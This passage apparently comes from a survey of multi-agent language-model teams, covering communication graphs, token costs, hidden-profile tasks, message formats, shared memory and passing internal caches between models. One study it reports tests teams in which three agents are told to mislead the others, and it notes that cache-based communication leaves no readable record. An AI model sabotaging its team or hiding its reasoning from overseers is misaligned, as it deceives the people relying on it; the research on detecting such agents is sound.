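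Graphs with fewer links tended to use more tokens (a correlation of about −0.4), although fewer links are usually taken to mean lower token use. On MATH, the chain used 2.9 times as many tokens as the fully connected graph. Yu and colleagues attribute this to agents writing longer answers when they see less of each other's work. With four identical agents, the graph network scored all candidates equally, so the choice depended on link count, which favoured graphs that used more tokens. On GSM8K, choosing this way used 1,711 tokens per question, compared with 1,249 for choosing at random from the same candidates and 927 for Codebook Agent's own predictor, which was trained on measured token use. Accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points.

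This seems to conflict with the savings that Suwannapichat and Li and their colleagues got from smaller graphs. The difference is probably because their methods also remove agents, which eliminates whole model calls, whereas Yu and colleagues' teams always had the same number of agents. A designer who wants to save tokens should first look for agents to remove, and measure token use before assuming that fewer links will lower it.

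### The choice of training questions

All these methods learn from a small number of questions, and the outcome depends on which ones. In *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained link probabilities for six GPT-4.1-nano agents, using either randomly chosen questions or questions that a program selected as informative. In half of the experiments, three of the agents were told to give wrong answers and mislead the others.

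| Benchmark | No training | Random questions | Selected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.6% | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| MMLU, three saboteurs | 75.7% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| GSM8K, three saboteurs | 91.0% | 92.9% | 93.8% |

When all the agents were honest, training on random questions added less than a tenth of a point on MMLU. It helped more when the team included saboteurs, presumably because cutting off an agent that lies is a clear improvement that the program can find.

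Accuracy varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On MMLU with saboteurs, the worst quarter of runs trained on random questions averaged 72.0%, compared with 73.4% for the worst quarter without training. An unlucky choice of questions can therefore leave a team worse off than no training. Using more random questions raised accuracy up to a point, after which it fell again.

To choose better questions, the program keeps several versions of the link probabilities and runs the team on each candidate question with every version. If all versions succeed or all fail, the question doesn't help identify the better links, and the program gives it no value. It prefers questions that only some versions solve, which are also the only ones Graph-GRPO can learn from. With selected questions, the worst quarter of runs rose to 76.3%. Selection uses about 0.8 million tokens, compared with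 0.12 million for the training itself, but random questions with a similar total number of tokens still averaged a point less.

If a paper reports only one training run per method, the differences between its results therefore reflect chance as well as the methods. Most of the learned methods above differ by one or two points, which is about as much as Yang, Dong and colleagues found between runs of the same method.

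### Agents that see only their neighbours

In the benchmarks above, every agent reads the whole question. *AgentsNet* (2025) is a benchmark of tasks in which each agent knows something that the rest don't. Each agent can exchange messages only with its neighbours in the graph, and the team has to solve one of five problems:

- *Colouring*: neighbours must choose different colours.
- *Matching*: agents pair off with a neighbour.
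- *Vertex cover*: the team picks as few coordinators as possible, such that every link has one at either end.
- *Leader election*: exactly one agent becomes the leader.
- *Consensus*: all agents settle on the same value.

Orogat and colleagues used these tasks in MAFBench, with 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents. Besides chains, hierarchies and fully connected graphs, they tested three kinds of network. In a *small-world* network, most links are local and a few are long shortcuts. In a *scale-free* network, a few agents have many links and most have few. A *Delaunay* network joins nearby points on a map into triangles, so it has no shortcuts. The table shows the results with 100 agents, as a success rate for colouring, matching and vertex cover and as success or failure for leader election and consensus.

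| Task | Small-world | Scale-free | Delaunay | Hierarchy | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 98% | 97% | 81% | 98% | – |
| Matching | 68% | 68% | 0% | 66% | 24% (50 agents) |
| Vertex cover | 81% | 85% | 80% | 72% | – |
| Leader election | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Consensus | fails | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |

No graph was best for every task. Colouring worked well on almost every graph, because an agent needs to know only its neighbours' colours. Agents reached consensus at every team size only on the fully connected graph, but they did badly at pairing off on it. When any agent can pair with any other, many probably approach the same partner at once. Orogat and colleagues recommend full or nearly full connectivity for leader election, although in their own results it succeeded only in very small teams.

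Two of the matching results need caution. The paper's table lists the same token count and running time for the Delaunay network's 0% in matching as for consensus on that network, so it may contain a copying error. With 50 agents, the fully connected graph had only three rounds for matching, while the other graphs had at least eleven. The fully connected graph's poor result may be partly due to having too little time to resolve conflicting offers.

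For the two tasks that need everyone's agreement, the number of rounds fits the formula $2D+1$, where $D$ is the number of steps needed to cross the graph. A fully connected graph has $D=1$ and gets three rounds. A chain of 16 agents has $D=15$ and gets 31 rounds, and a chain of 50 would get 99. Orogat and colleagues left out chains that needed more than 40 rounds, so the lack of results for chains of 50 and 100 agents doesn't mean that they failed.

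The extra rounds made sparse graphs use more tokens. On consensus with 100 agents, the fully connected graph succeeded with 2.6 million tokens, while the small-world network failed after 15 rounds and 10.7 million tokens. Even a chain of only 16 agents used 5.2 million. A fully connected graph carries far more messages per round, but here it needed so few rounds that it used the fewest tokens. It was also the only reliable graph.

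Consensus doesn't require full connectivity, though. Orogat and colleagues didn't test a star in this experiment, because they used the fully connected graph to represent centralised communication. In a star with 100 agents, the hub could collect every agent's value and announce one for all to adopt. That would take two steps and 198 messages, although the hub would have to read 99 of them.

Orogat and colleagues conclude that coordination is determined by the communication graph, "not by agent intelligence". The results in *AgentsNet* contradict this. On sparse networks of 4 to 16 agents, five of the ten models tested reached consensus in at least 99% of runs, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 69%. In leader election on the same kinds of graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded in 19% of runs and the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 96%. MAFBench ran each configuration once with a single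 model, so the failures it recorded on small sparse networks may reflect that model's limits as much as the graph's. If a sparse team can't agree, adding links or using a better model may help, and in teams of up to 16 agents the better model may be enough by itself.

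## What should agents tell each other, and where should they write it?

A communication graph determines which agents read a message, but the message must also contain something they need. Communication matters most in tasks where no agent has all the facts.

### How a team agrees on the wrong option

Suppose three agents have to choose between carrier A and carrier B for a year's parcels. All three know that A's quote is $900 lower. Each also knows of a different $400 charge that A adds later and B doesn't, for heavy parcels, remote addresses or insurance. Together the charges come to $1,200, so B is $300 cheaper. But an agent that knows of only one charge would find A $500 cheaper, and one that knows of two would still find A $100 cheaper.

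The first agent points out A's lower quote and proposes A. The second accounts for the charge it knows about, still finds A cheaper, and agrees. It doesn't mention the charge, because the charge doesn't change its conclusion. The third agent does the same calculation and has heard two others recommend A. All three vote for A. More rounds don't help, because everyone already agrees and nobody knows there is anything left to ask.

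Psychologists call such a task a *hidden profile*. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study human groups, which tend to discuss facts that everyone knows and neglect those that only one member knows.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) turned the design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for teams of agents. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from experiments with people and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when given only the shared facts and one agent's private ones.

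Across 15 models, agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, scored 75 percentage points lower after discussion than with all the facts. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy with all the facts reliably predicted how well its teams pooled information. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

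People also struggle with these tasks. On the three that the researchers wrote, 38.5% of participants chose correctly after a 15-minute group chat, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. For GPT-4.1 agents, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%.

### Do agents fail to share facts or to use them?

Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. In one version, a "secretary" agent summarised the discussion after every round. In another, a program added everything an agent knew to its first message. A third version, Exchange-then-Decide, had two rounds in which each agent stated one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

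| Communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange-then-Decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| All facts in the first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that agents didn't mention them. A secretary can only summarise what agents have said. In the carrier example, the secretary would write that A is $900 cheaper and that everyone agrees.

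The silence is partly due to the prompts, which asked for replies of one or two sentences and didn't tell agents that the others knew different things. On the three hand-written tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents about this difference raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still far below the 73.3% for an agent with all the facts.

Adding a dissenter had mixed effects. When one of four GPT-4.1 agents was told to argue against the others, the team's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash teams from 88.9% to 30.6%, because they were already pooling their facts well on these tasks.

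Copying all the facts into the first message works in HiddenBench because each agent knows only a few sentences. When each agent has read a hundred pages, copying everything uses too many tokens, so the agents have to select what to send.

### Three ways in which a message can fail

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three possible causes of a wrong answer. The message may leave out something essential because of its format, the sender may choose the wrong facts, or the reader may misuse a complete message. Chu and Shen built tasks for which a program can calculate the best possible prediction, and recorded which facts reached the reader.

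Their test of the format asks whether agents can send probabilities instead of facts. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Each agent alone correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever its connector is. Exchanging these probabilities therefore reveals nothing, while exchanging the connector types settles the question. In general, the loss is

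$$\Delta_P = H(Y\mid S,P)-H(Y\mid S,U)$$

Here $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer $Y$. $S$ is what every agent knows, $U$ is all their private evidence, and $P$ is the list of the agents' probabilities, assuming each agent calculates its own correctly. In the connector example, the loss equals the full uncertainty of a coin toss.

In a harder version that added capacities and temperature limits to the connectors, the best way of combining the probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, while sending the specifications gave 60. The two Qwen models tested had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so all 16 errors came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

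Estimates are enough when private facts simply add up, as they do with the carriers. If each agent reports that A is $500 cheaper by its own reckoning, a program can add the three estimates and subtract the shared $900 twice, because it is counted three times: $1{,}500-1{,}800=-300$. This gives the correct result, that B is $300 cheaper. Averaging the estimates would give $500 in favour of A. For probabilities, the same correction uses the logarithm of the odds, $\operatorname{logit} p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

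$$\operatorname{logit} p = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{logit} p_i-(n-1)\operatorname{logit} p_S$$

where $p_i$ is agent $i$'s probability and $p_S$ is the probability based on the shared facts alone. Chu and Shen tested this with three agents that each had a separate, imperfect sensor reading from a machine, and the formula recovered the exact answer every time. It requires the private observations to be independent of each other once the true answer and the shared facts are known. If two agents know about the same surcharge, it counts the surcharge twice.

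The test of selection is a lookup in which one agent has an error code and another has a repair manual with 16 or 64 entries, each a yes or no. Under a limit of 64 tokens, sending as many entries as would fit gave 74 right answers out of 100. When the first agent sent its code before the other replied, both Qwen models got all 100 right. But asking first needs more model calls, and with the larger model it used 12,203 tokens of computation per question instead of 4,680. It also depends on the agent including its code in the request. Google's small model Gemma-4-E4B left the code out in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first gave it no advantage.

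### What a fixed message format can do

The lookup experiment used a typed format, in which each message consists of entries such as "E017=1". The model chooses which entries to send and a program copies their values, so a sender can't misquote a fact, but it can still leave one out. When agents took turns sending specifications in the connector task, the larger Qwen model made seven errors, and in each case a fact it needed was missing. The instructions caused many of the omissions by advising the first speaker to send at most two facts, although it needed to send three and all three would have fit within its token limit.

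Asking was unnecessary once a program wrote the manual as a string of hexadecimal digits, which fits 64 entries into about 30 tokens instead of 460. The model then answered all 50 test questions correctly from a single message.

Compact messages are harder to read, however. A manual of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the model reading it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and all 25 with up to 32,768. Decoding the message therefore used some of the tokens that the format had saved.

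Fixed formats can also keep a team from finishing, as happened in some runs of the experiment with enforced roles. A format is most useful when designers know in advance which fields matter. In the carrier case, a form with a line for every extra charge would have made the agents report all three.

### Sending probabilities instead of decisions

Agents often tell each other only what they would do. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show how this can lose information that a probability keeps. In a small version of their example, Alice and Bob must choose between actions 1 and 0. Three bits, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, determine the probability that action 1 is right:

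$$p=0.5+0.20\,b_1+0.15\,b_1b_2+0.10\,b_1b_2b_3$$

Alice sees $b_1$ and $b_3$, and Bob sees $b_2$. Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Then $p=0.5+0.20-0.15-0.10=0.45$, so action 0 is slightly better.

Alice speaks first. The terms that involve Bob's bit average out to zero for her, so her estimate is 0.70. If she says only "action 1", Bob can infer that $b_1$ is +1. His estimate is $0.70-0.15=0.55$, so he also says "action 1". He would have said the same if $b_2$ had been +1, so Alice learns nothing about his bit and they settle on the wrong action. If they exchange probabilities instead, Alice can infer Bob's bit from his 0.55, so she revises her estimate to 0.45 and chooses action 0. With these numbers, exchanging only actions leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time.

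Exchanging probabilities over several rounds helps here because Bob can infer one of Alice's bits from her first number and combine it with his own. It wouldn't help with the two connectors, because both agents would say 50% every time.

Real models have to report *calibrated* probabilities for others to rely on them, meaning that things given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on six-by-six mazes in which one agent saw half of the map and the other saw the rest. The agents exchanged messages before each move. Stating probabilities worked no better than stating the preferred move for three of the models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini.

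The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability, taking the previous message into account. After four rounds of messages, the correction at least doubled the success rate of every model. Some of the improvement comes from the layout of the mazes, which run from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a rule that replaced every preference for up or left with an even chance of down or right did about as well as the trained network. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the rule.

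Agents did worse when they sent each other more text. When each agent received the other's full response, including any reasoning it showed, the success rate was close to zero, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. Sharing everything nearly solved the problem in HiddenBench, but those agents received a few clear facts. The maze agents received each other's reasoning about half a map, which can be long without including the information the other agent lacks.

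### A controller that asks for missing facts

Instead of relying on agents to volunteer facts, a program can manage the discussion. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, have every agent report its probability for each option after each message. The program then calculates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message repeated old points or added evidence, how long the discussion has become, and whether the group has become confident too early. Based on these numbers, it chooses what should happen next:

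- *Challenge* asks the agent that disagrees most with the group to look for evidence against the leading option.
- *Clarify* asks that agent to explain its disagreement.
- *Seek evidence* asks the agent that has spoken least for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned.
- *Route* asks the agent that has spoken least for a short list of facts that separate the options.
- *Vote*, in some versions, ends the discussion.

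In the carrier example, the group would be confident in A after the first message, although that message added no private fact, so the program would issue a challenge. If the next messages repeated that A has the lower quote, the program would ask the quietest agent for something new, and the agents would start to share the surcharges.

A statistical check also limits poor choices. The program tries every possible intervention separately, sees how each would change a score for the state of the discussion, and measures how far the proposed one falls short of the best. Earlier discussions provide a threshold that this shortfall should rarely exceed, for example in at most 10% of cases. If the shortfall exceeds it, the program uses the best intervention instead. The guarantee covers only the score after one step, not how often the final answer is right. The check also takes a lot of computation,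 because every intervention it tries needs a new message and new probabilities from all the agents, and only one of these branches enters the discussion.

On HiddenBench, average accuracy over 12 models rose from 26% with agents speaking in turn to 83% with the program. Choosing interventions with fixed rules worked slightly better than using a language model or a trained network. Removing *route* reduced accuracy most, so a large part of the benefit comes from asking quiet agents for their facts.

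Babu and colleagues also report that the program beat agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them, by 13 points on average. The two may have been tested on different sets of tasks, because the program's scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests 45 tasks, while the baseline scores seem to cover all 65. The paper also doesn't compare the program with Exchange-then-Decide, which needs no controller and reached 73% to 80% on 18 tasks with other models. So it is unclear how much the adaptive choice of interventions adds to a simple rule that everyone must first share some facts.

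### Dialogue, summaries, shared documents and internal states

The same facts can travel in different media. The table compares four of them.

| Medium | What it preserves | What it costs | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Whatever agents choose to say | Each agent rereads a growing transcript | Agents that volunteer what others lack |
| Summary | The points the summariser selects | An extra model call, but less for others to read | A summariser that recognises which details matter |
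| Shared memory | Facts that agents write down, available to later readers | Reading and updating one document | Rules for who may change what |
| Internal state | Potentially everything the sender has read | Large data transfers and no readable record | The same model, or a trained translator between models |

Shared memory reduces how much agents have to read if they replace outdated entries. Suppose six agents each write 500 tokens per round. After three rounds, the transcript has 9,000 tokens, and every agent reads all of it before speaking again. A shared document that holds only the 2,000 tokens still relevant is less than a quarter as long. But agents can delete facts or overwrite each other's work, as the programming teams did when they edited the same file, and a shared document doesn't help with a fact that nobody writes down. The next section covers an experiment in which shared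 memory did better than debate.

### Passing a model's internal state

When agents communicate in text, the sender must put its work into words, and the receiver must process those words from the beginning. Some systems instead pass the sender's stored calculations, called its KV cache. A receiving agent running on the same model can continue from that cache as if it had read the text itself. *Agent Primitives* (2026) builds teams this way and therefore uses one model for all its agents.

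LatentMAS, introduced by Zou, Qiu and colleagues in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), goes further by letting agents reason without writing words. A model normally turns the output of its last layer into a word and then reads that word as its next input. LatentMAS instead feeds the output back in directly, after adjusting it to resemble ordinary input. An agent reasons this way for up to 80 steps. The program then places that agent's cache, which contains both the text it read and these wordless steps, in front of the next agent's cache. Only the last agent writes text, and the method requires no training.

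On nine benchmarks with small Qwen3 models, LatentMAS scored on average 2.8% higher than teams that communicated in text and were arranged in a chain, and 4.6% higher than text teams whose specialists reported to a summariser. It generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast. On GSM8K with the smallest model, however, the text team scored 89.8% and LatentMAS 88.2%. A single agent was usually faster than LatentMAS but less accurate. The comparison did not include self-consistency.

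Passing the whole cache also makes a team more like one agent. It is close to what Xu and colleagues did when they imitated a workflow with a single conversation in which every role reads everything that came before.

### Does the receiver use the message?

A gain over a team that communicates in text doesn't prove that the agents told each other anything useful. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiving agent the cache from a different question. If the message matters, the wrong cache should lower accuracy.

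LatentMAS can pass on facts that the receiver lacks. In one test, only the sender saw a list of four invented names, each with a code word, and the receiver had to say which name belonged to a given word. With Qwen3-8B and the right cache, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read an irrelevant list, the receiver got 23% to 25% right, about the same as guessing.

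On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver also reads the question, giving it the cache from a different question did almost no harm. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, accuracy was 93.68% with either cache. Over seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the right cache was never more than 1.5 points better. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a normal cache in that position, but which question it came from hardly mattered. LatentMAS's gains on such benchmarks therefore probably have little to do with what one agent told another about the question.

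### Internal states between different models

Two different models can't read each other's caches directly. *Cache-to-Cache*, by Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), trains a network, the *fuser*, to translate between them, leaving both models unchanged. Both models read the same question. The fuser then converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and adds it to the second model's own cache, layer by layer. A switch can turn off this addition at layers where it doesn't help.

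With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, this raised average accuracy by 3.1 to 5.4 points over sending text, depending on the sender. In one comparison, it took 0.45 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 for text. The text teams had no comparable training, whereas the fuser learned from 500,000 examples. The fuser also has 478 million parameters, almost as many as the 596 million in the receiving model.

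A control experiment suggests that the fuser's training accounts for most of the gain. With a Qwen2.5 model as the sender, the receiver's average accuracy rose by 11.0 points over working alone. With a copy of the receiver as the sender, it rose by 9.5 points, so the second model's different knowledge added only about 1.5 points. In Cheng and colleagues' test with the invented names, the published fuser for another pair of models passed on no detectable information. This may be because both models always read the same text during training, so the fuser never had to transmit facts that the receiver lacked.

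*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) addresses this case by passing much more of the cache between different models. When the receiver couldn't see the source text, its method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of Qwen3 models and benchmarks. In a smaller experiment in that paper, a few selected parts of the cache were enough if the receiver had also read the text, but it needed far more if it hadn't.

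In Qwen3-8B, the key-value cache takes up roughly 150 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, so a 2,000-token context takes about 300 megabytes, compared with perhaps 10 kilobytes for the text itself. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that shrinks the cache by keeping only 10% to 20% of the positions. The savings may be smaller in tasks where communication matters most, because the receiver needs more of what the sender read.

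Each pair of sender and receiver also needs its own translator, so a team of five models that each send to the other four would need 20 Cache-to-Cache fusers. Teams that use models through a company's API usually can't access the caches.

People also can't read a cache, so a designer can no longer find where a mistake began by reading a transcript. LatentMAS includes a debugging mode that turns the hidden steps into text, and *KVMARK* proposes a watermark that shows whether someone has altered a cache as it passes between agents.

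## Which of the three matters most when they are varied in the same study?

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing about a team, and each used its own models, tasks and baselines. A designer therefore can't decide what to try first by comparing a 6-point gain from mixing models in one paper with a 1-point gain from a learned graph in another. A fair comparison requires a study that changes several things while keeping the model and the questions the same. Two studies do this on a reasonable scale.

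### Tuning prompts before searching for a structure

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, wrote a search program called MASS that works in three stages.

In the first stage, a prompt optimiser rewrites an agent's instructions, adds up to three worked examples that the model solved correctly, and keeps the version that scores best on validation questions. MASS does this for a single agent and then for several small teams, which it later uses as building blocks: parallel solvers with a vote, an agent that criticises and revises an answer, a debate, a summariser for long texts, and a step that runs code.

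The second stage searches for a structure. MASS divides each block's score by the score of the single tuned agent, which gives a ratio $I_i$, and keeps block $i$ as an option with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{I_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{I_j/t}},\qquad t=0.05$$

If debate scores 1.03 times as high as the single agent, voting 1.00 times and revision 0.97 times, the probabilities are 54%, 30% and 16%. MASS draws ten teams of at most ten agents from the options that remain and keeps the best team.

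The third stage tunes all the prompts again inside the chosen team, because a prompt that worked in a small block may not suit an agent that now works with different agents.

The table shows the score after each step with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, so the scores themselves are out of date. The averages cover eight benchmarks and are recalculated from the individual scores, because the published averages are off by up to half a point.

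| Step | Average | MATH | HotpotQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, plain prompt | 63.5 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 68.8 |
| One agent, tuned prompt | 68.0 | 79.3 | 59.7 | 67.0 |
| Best small team, tuned prompts (stage 1) | 74.2 | 80.0 | 62.5 | 80.3 |
| Best structure found (stage 2) | 77.3 | 83.0 | 65.2 | 85.0 |
| Prompts tuned again (stage 3) | 78.8 | 84.7 | 69.9 | 86.5 |

Prompt tuning alone accounts for about 6 of the 15 points, with 4.5 from tuning the single agent and 1.5 from the final round of tuning. The search for a structure added about 3. The remaining 6 points combine the effects of prompts and structure, because the step from the tuned agent to the best small team both adds agents and tunes their prompts. On the programming benchmark MBPP, this step added 13 points, probably because the team could run its program on test cases and the single agent couldn't.

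Few structures helped. On HotpotQA, only debate beat the single tuned agent, by about 3%, while the other blocks made no difference or lowered the score. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a test of predicting a program's output.

The final teams allow a cleaner comparison than the stages do. MASS chose nine parallel solvers and a vote for MATH, and five solvers and a vote for the reading benchmark DROP. Both designs are self-consistency with tuned prompts. An ordinary nine-way vote with a plain prompt scored 77.3 on MATH and 74.1 on DROP, while MASS scored 84.7 and 90.5. The gain over plain voting on these two benchmarks therefore came almost entirely from the prompts. GPTSwarm, which learns only the communication graph, scored 76.0 on MATH, slightly less than the plain vote.

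The budgets were roughly similar. On MATH with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, MASS cost $0.0014 per question and scored 81.0, while the vote cost $0.0010 and scored 69.3.

Each stage's gain depends on the order of the stages. If MASS had searched for a structure first, some of the gain now attributed to the prompts would have been attributed to the structure. Zhou and colleagues tried the search without tuning the prompts first, but only on HotpotQA, where it did worse.

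### What a search throws away

In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used AFlow, the search program that edits workflows in a tree, but kept every workflow it tried, not just the best. They collected 28,568 workflows for 26 kinds of logic and number puzzle, such as Sudoku, whose answers a program can check. GPT-5.4 wrote the workflows, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano ran them without tools, using at most 20 calls per puzzle.

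An AI agent then looked through the workflows' code and prompts for features that predict the score. To test a feature, Cadet and colleagues split each puzzle's workflows into those with the feature and those without, and subtracted the second group's average score from the first's. For quantities such as prompt length, they split at the median. They found the features in one set of searches and tested them on *held-out* searches, which the agent had not seen. They put all the workflows from a search in the same set, because those workflows are edited versions of each other.

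The table shows the median difference over puzzles, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Searches used to find it | Held-out searches |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with isolated parallel solvers | −0.036 | −0.045 |
| Uses shared memory | +0.072 | +0.135 |
| Longer prompts than the median | +0.073 | +0.118 |

The effect of shared memory is stable across the two sets of searches. It appears to double on the held-out searches because three of the 13 puzzles had too few workflows for a held-out comparison, and the effect on all three had been below the average of the rest. On the other ten, the median was already about 0.14 in the first set of searches. Over all 13 puzzles, the effect is probably closer to 7 points than to 13.

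Cadet and colleagues summarise this result as shared memory beating debate, but the +0.135 compares workflows that use shared memory with all workflows that don't. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the average score of workflows that consist of a single pattern:

| Pattern | Average score | Cost per 20 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in successive steps | 9% | $0.05 |
| Isolated solvers, then one aggregator | 15% | $0.07 |
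| Debate | 17% | $0.09 |
| Debate with a moderator | 19% | $0.12 |
| Shared memory | 25% | $0.20 |
| Coordinator and workers | 15% | $0.21 |

Shared memory scored 8 points higher than debate and cost about twice as much. Except for the coordinator pattern, patterns that cost more scored higher, so extra computation could explain much of the ranking. The averages also don't adjust for which puzzles each pattern was run on.

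With three workers and two rounds, both patterns take seven calls, but the shared document costs more because it keeps growing and every worker rereads all of it. The patterns also differ in order: agents in a debate all revise at the same time, whereas workers with a shared document take turns, so each one can build on what the previous one wrote. The comparison therefore changes structure as well as communication.

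Shared memory can also do worse than separate memories. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) covers a different use of memory, in which programming agents keep lessons from earlier tasks. It reports that agents with their own memories did better than agents that shared one. It attributes this to the agents' roles, since a lesson that a debugging agent writes down may mislead the agent that plans the work.

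### How far the contrasts can be trusted

These features were not assigned to workflows at random. AFlow mostly edits workflows that already score well, so features that its optimiser tends to add late in a search will appear mainly in descendants of good workflows. Cadet and colleagues noticed that the round number predicted the score, so they hid it from the agent that looked for features, but this doesn't remove the bias. If shared memory or longer prompts are more common in later rounds, they will still seem to raise scores partly because the earlier workflows were already good.

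The tests cover only the 13 puzzles on which a workflow's features predicted its score reasonably well. Some of the excluded puzzles were too hard, with scores near zero. But on the maze puzzle, which was also excluded, the average score was 48% and workflows differed widely in ways the features could not explain.

Prompt length is a rough measure because a long prompt might contain a procedure, an output format or a lot of repetition. Cadet and colleagues don't claim that length itself causes the gain. Useful instructions are a plausible explanation for it, since procedures helped in the MAFBench role experiment where job titles did nothing. However, prompt length doesn't show whether the agents had different prompts, which is what role specialisation means.

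Workflows whose prompts had more slots, the places where the program inserts text, also scored higher (+0.059 on the held-out searches). This prompt feature is even harder to interpret, because the number of slots partly reflects which communication pattern the workflow uses. An isolated solver's prompt has only one kind of slot, for the problem, while a shared-memory worker's prompt has four, for the problem, the document, the worker's number and the round.

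Cadet and colleagues also measured how well the features together predict scores. Features of the code, such as which patterns a workflow uses, explained 52% of the variance on validation searches, and adding prompt features raised this to 64%. These figures don't show that code matters four times as much as prompts. The predictors also included the type and difficulty of the puzzle, so part of the 52% may just reflect that some puzzles are harder. The 12 points added by prompts also exclude any variance that code and prompt features could both explain, because that was already counted in the 52%.

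### Changing one thing in a small team

Suppose the designer of the parcel-shipping team lets the checker send a wrong total back to the solver. This changes the checker's role, but it also adds an arrow to the communication graph, because the solver now reads the checker's objections. If the solver has to run a second time, that adds a step to the workflow too. If accuracy rises, the cause could be the checker's judgement, the content of its objections or just the second attempt.

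Changing the structure causes a similar problem. If three solvers replace one, the checker receives three totals, and its instructions don't cover the case where two agree and the third differs. Rewriting the instructions changes a role as well as the structure, but leaving them alone means testing three solvers with a badly briefed checker.

A change to one agent's prompt also affects the agents that read its output. If the planner's new instructions make it list every surcharge, the solver receives a longer, different text even though the solver itself hasn't changed. For this reason, *MASPO* (2026) tunes a team's prompts jointly. Yue and colleagues add that good prompts can make a poorly structured workflow look competitive.

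Bad prompts can likewise make a structure look useless. When Zhou and colleagues moved their untuned debate from Gemini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same prompts, the debate solved none of the MBPP problems, while a single call solved 67.5%.

Effects that depend on each other also defeat the usual *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time. Take two possible improvements to the checker: a procedure for finding mistakes, and access to the solver's full working. These invented accuracies assume that the procedure is useful only if the checker can see the working:

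| | Checker sees only the total | Checker sees the working |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 60% | 62% |
| Procedure | 61% | 75% |

Adding one improvement at a time to the plain team gives gains of 1 and 2 points, so a researcher who does only this would conclude that neither matters. Removing one at a time from the full team gives losses of 13 and 14 points, which suggests that both matter a lot. Those losses add up to 27 points, although the two improvements together raise the score by only 15. Both sets of measurements are correct, but all four combinations are needed to see that the improvements work together. Their *interaction* is $(75-62)-(61-60)=12$ points.

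Such interactions do occur in real teams. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) tuned the prompts of teams with different structures. Tuning a single agent's prompt helped on all five tasks in one comparison, but tuning a team's prompts changed accuracy by between −16 and +24 points, depending on the task and structure. Averaged over structures, tuning helped on seven of nine tasks. It worked better when agents used a structured message format and worse in larger teams. These results are less favourable to prompt tuning than those of MASS, which tunes prompts again after choosing the structure and keeps the best version.

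### Studies that change all three

*Learning What to Retain* comes close to covering all three routes in one system. *Learning What to Retain* (2026) describes a program that chooses each agent's role and model, decides what the agents write to and read from a shared memory, and stops the team when it has done enough. The ablation replaces one of these choices at a time with a simple default:

| What changes | GSM-Hard (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
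|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.6% | 89.8% |
| Random roles | 68.4% | 85.9% |
| Random models | 56.5% | 71.9% |
| No filter on the shared memory | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| Always runs to the maximum length | 70.1% | 86.7% |

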